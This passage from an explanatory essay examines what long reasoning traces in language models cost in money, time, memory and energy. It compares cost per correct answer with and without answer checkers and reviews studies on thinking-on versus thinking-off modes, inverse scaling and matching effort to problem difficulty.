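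Nemotron's 28 runs at the token limit on the random unsatisfiable formulas were among the most expensive, but they produced only one right verdict. Together they would have cost about $19 at Astra's rates. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a run can use up its limit before it writes any visible answer, and that the customer still pays for it. OpenAI suggests setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out, which would cost up to a dollar at Astra's rates.

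A model with a low price per token can still give expensive answers if it uses many tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models differ widely in how many tokens they use, and that the Magistral models used exceptionally many. Sol's rates are a quarter of Astra's, so Sol costs more if it uses more than four times as many tokens on the same problem. Prices and trace lengths also change quickly. Astra's output rate fell from $50 to $40 between versions 6 and 6.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that the new models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

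### Time, memory and energy

Because a model writes its output one token at a time, adding processors does little to shorten the wait for a long trace. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, the 555-token answer takes about 6 seconds and the 8,385-token answer takes about 84 seconds. A trace of 65,536 tokens, the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached on planning tasks, would take about 11 minutes.

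Customers can pay more for faster answers. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast service until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. OpenAI also offers a 40% discount to customers who can wait up to eight hours. The 34-cent answer in the table would cost about 21 cents with the eight-hour wait and just over a dollar with Ultrafast at three times the standard rate.

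Long traces also take up memory. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores intermediate results for every token, and its attention mechanism reads them back each time it writes a new one. With a 1,000-token prompt, writing 8,385 tokens instead of 555 produces 15 times as many tokens but requires about 60 times as much reading back. Total computation rises by less than that because reading back is only part of it. Very long contexts do cost extra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an output rate 1.5 times as high when the prompt has more than 272,000 tokens.

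Conventional programs need far fewer computing resources than language models. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues compared with language models ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues write that the language models used "orders of magnitude more energy and wall-clock time", but don't give measurements of either.

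The size of the hardware exaggerates the difference, because a company serves many users from the same processors at once and a single plan uses only a share of them. The planners also received tasks that were already in a formal language. For a problem in ordinary English, a fair comparison would include the work of translating it, whether by a person or a model. Still, the planners almost certainly use less energy, because they run for only a few seconds on one core. If a problem is already in a form that a solver can read and solve in seconds, generating a long reasoning trace makes little sense.

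### The price of a correct answer

A cheap answer that is usually wrong can cost more than an expensive one that is usually right. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a user with a free checker who retries until an answer passes needs 1/p attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

c / p.

Suppose a quick attempt uses 1 unit of compute and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long one uses 20 units and succeeds 90% of the time. A correct answer then takes 5 units on average with quick attempts and about 22 with long ones. Quick attempts can also run in parallel. Eleven of them would use 11 units, include at least one correct answer 91% of the time, and finish when the slowest one does.

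The long attempt becomes cheaper when quick attempts succeed less than 4.5% of the time. To see where this happens, we can apply the same prices to the success rates *ZebraLogic* reports for logic grids.

| Possible combinations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: success rate | Cost per correct grid | DeepSeek-R1: success rate | Cost per correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 84.7% | 1.2 | 98.4% | 20 |
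| 1,000 to 1 million | 28.9% | 3.5 | 95.7% | 21 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 4.0% | 25 | 73.5% | 27 |
| Over 10 billion | 1.0% | 100 | 28.5% | 70 |

When a checker is available, the reasoning model is a waste of money on small grids, about as good value as the standard model on large ones, and cheaper on the largest. These comparisons are rough because the real price ratio varies with the puzzle. The formula also assumes that every grid in a row of the table is equally hard. If a model solves some grids easily and others almost never, its average success rate makes retrying look cheaper than it is. GPT-4o, for example, failed all 128 attempts on almost a third of the *ZebraLogic* puzzles.

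Checking answers can also take resources. If checking one answer takes more than about 4.4 units, the long attempts in the first example use fewer units in total than the short ones, because they need fewer checks.

Without a checker, the quick attempts in that example are nearly useless, because four out of five answers are wrong and there is no way to tell which. Voting may not help much either, as it didn't help GPT-4o much on *ZebraLogic*.

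The price of the answer may hardly matter in such cases. If acting on a wrong answer costs w, the expected cost of using one unchecked answer is 1 + 0.8w for the quick attempt and 20 + 0.1w for the long one. The long attempt is better once w exceeds about 27 units. At Astra's rates, where a quick attempt costs 3 cents, 27 units is about 80 cents, which is less than the cost of a timetable that puts two classes in the same room.

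### Many short answers or one long one

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) make the strongest experimental case for short attempts in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. They switched off its reasoning by starting its output with a thinking section that contained only a sentence saying the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to writing its solution.

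Ma and colleagues compared a model with thinking on and off across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal proof. With thinking off, it used between a fifth and a half as many tokens. It did about as well on the two sets of formal proofs, even with a single attempt. On the other five benchmarks, it did worse with one attempt but caught up as the number of attempts grew, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

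They also compared the two modes at equal token budgets by making the model give its final answer once it reached the limit. With 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 mathematics exam, it scored 51.3% with thinking off and 28.9% with thinking on. This test is harsh on thinking because it interrupts a model trained to write thousands of tokens, but it shows that cutting off a long trace is a bad way to save money. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with thinking on when it had a single attempt, but better with thinking off when it had two or more.

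Ma and colleagues found that when Lean could check the proofs, many short attempts did as well as one full-length attempt and used a quarter of the tokens in total. The wait, measured by the number of tokens in the longest attempt, was a seventh as long.

The results on mathematics exams show how much of this depends on the checker. For these exams, the researchers chose an answer by a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The table compares how often at least one attempt was right with how often the vote picked a right answer.

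| Exam and token limit | Thinking on: any attempt right | Thinking on: vote right | Thinking off: any attempt right | Thinking off: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 53.7% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |

On AIME 2025, no-thinking leads by almost 14 points if someone can pick out the right answer, but by only about 3 points, or one question out of 30, when the answer is chosen by vote. The programming benchmark was an exception in that thinking did better with one attempt even at low budgets, possibly because turning it off saved few tokens. Voting also doesn't work well for programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text.

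Even with thinking off, the model differed from a standard model because it wrote out solutions step by step and had learned from R1's traces. A Qwen model with the same architecture but no such training did much worse on the proofs, the AIME exams and the programming problems. Some of the benefit of reasoning training therefore remains when the model doesn't write a long trace.

None of the seven benchmarks consists of logic puzzles, but the evidence on puzzles favors reasoning models. o1-preview beat 32 attempts by GPT-4o on *ZebraLogic*, and Apple's researchers found a similar advantage for reasoning models on medium-sized puzzles at equal budgets. GPT-4o had no reasoning training, which may explain part of the difference. The puzzles may also need more dependent steps than fit in a short solution, in which case extra short attempts all fail in the same way. *A Survey on Self-Improving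 Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation in general works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

### When longer traces come with more mistakes

Long reasoning can also be wasted on easy problems. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models used far more tokens than standard models on simple arithmetic, with hardly any gain in accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

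In one almost trivial task, the prompt stated that the user had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In the reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

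The constraint task used 200 Zebra-type puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8. Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "natural" test, they had each model answer every puzzle five times and ranked the answers from shortest to longest. In the "controlled" test, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning.

In the natural test, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers, and R1's accuracy fell the most. The models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, but in the longest they often tried one hypothesis after another and went back over deductions they had already made.

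This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model may write more when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose a model solves a puzzle within 3,000 tokens in 60% of runs and then stops. In the other 40%, it continues to 10,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. Its short traces are always right and its long ones are right only half the time, but stopping every run at 3,000 tokens would lower its overall accuracy from 80% to 60%.

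The controlled test comes closer to measuring cause and effect, and its results were mixed. R1 got worse with more reasoning. Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered. Most of o3's changes were small enough to be chance, but it improved on the eight-by-eight grids, the only ones without distracting clues. Irrelevant information may therefore do more harm than the length of the reasoning. The models also followed the requested length only loosely.

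Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to bring out the problem, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. In Heyman and Zylberberg's graph-colouring tests, higher effort greatly reduced errors. More reasoning therefore doesn't generally harm performance on constraint problems, even among models from 2025. But an unusually long trace is a useful warning sign, whatever the cause, and MAKER discarded long replies for this reason.

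### Matching effort to the problem

Extra effort is most useful where it most improves the chance of a correct answer, which isn't always on the hardest problems. Suppose a long attempt takes 19 more units of effort than a quick one, and raises the success rate from 98% to 99% on a small puzzle, from 20% to 90% on a medium one, and from 0% to 1% on a huge one. Each additional correct answer then takes about 27 extra units on the medium puzzle and 1,900 on either of the others.

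Verma argues that although token use didn't follow how hard the problems were for a solver, this doesn't show whether the models wasted tokens, because we don't know how accurate they would have been with more or fewer. To find out, researchers would have to run the same problems at several levels of effort. By the same reasoning, the models in Apple's study may have been sensible to reduce their effort near the point of collapse, if more tokens wouldn't have helped.

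Current models set much of their own reasoning effort. According to Anthropic, Claude determines whether and how much to think for each request, and the user's effort setting only influences this. At a low setting, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and even the highest setting doesn't guarantee that it will think. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on tasks that seem simple.

This works well if a model can tell which tasks are simple, but that is hard with constraint problems. Changing one symbol can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, even though the two versions look almost identical. GPT-5 wrote very little on the "easy" Solo puzzles and failed them all, possibly because it misjudged how hard they were. Anthropic advises developers who change how often Claude thinks to test the change on a sample of their own requests, comparing answer quality, token use and waiting time.

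Other methods try to shorten the trace itself. Ma and colleagues list several, including putting a token budget in the prompt, training on short correct traces, and rewarding models for shorter reasoning. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposes stopping the model from writing words such as "wait". That could be risky on strict problems, because von Recum and colleagues' experiments suggest that such expressions of doubt help models recover from errors.

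Rewarding brevity can also train a model to guess instead of working through hard problems. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 0.03 points per thousand tokens. Working through a puzzle that needs 20,000 tokens, with a 50% chance of success, then scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points on average. An immediate guess that is almost certainly wrong scores about 0, so training would favor guessing. Average token use would fall, and most of the lost accuracy would be on the hardest problems.

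With a checker, the user doesn't have to predict how hard a problem is. The system can make a quick attempt, check it, and make a long one only if the quick one fails. If a quick attempt uses 1 unit of compute and solves 85% of the problems, and a long attempt uses 20 units, the average is 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 units per problem, instead of 20 for always making the long attempt. If the quick attempt solves only 20% of them, the average is 17, which is still a small saving. The method works less well when the quick answer is that no solution exists. Without a proof, the checker can't confirm that answer, so the user has to run a longer attempt or a complete solver.
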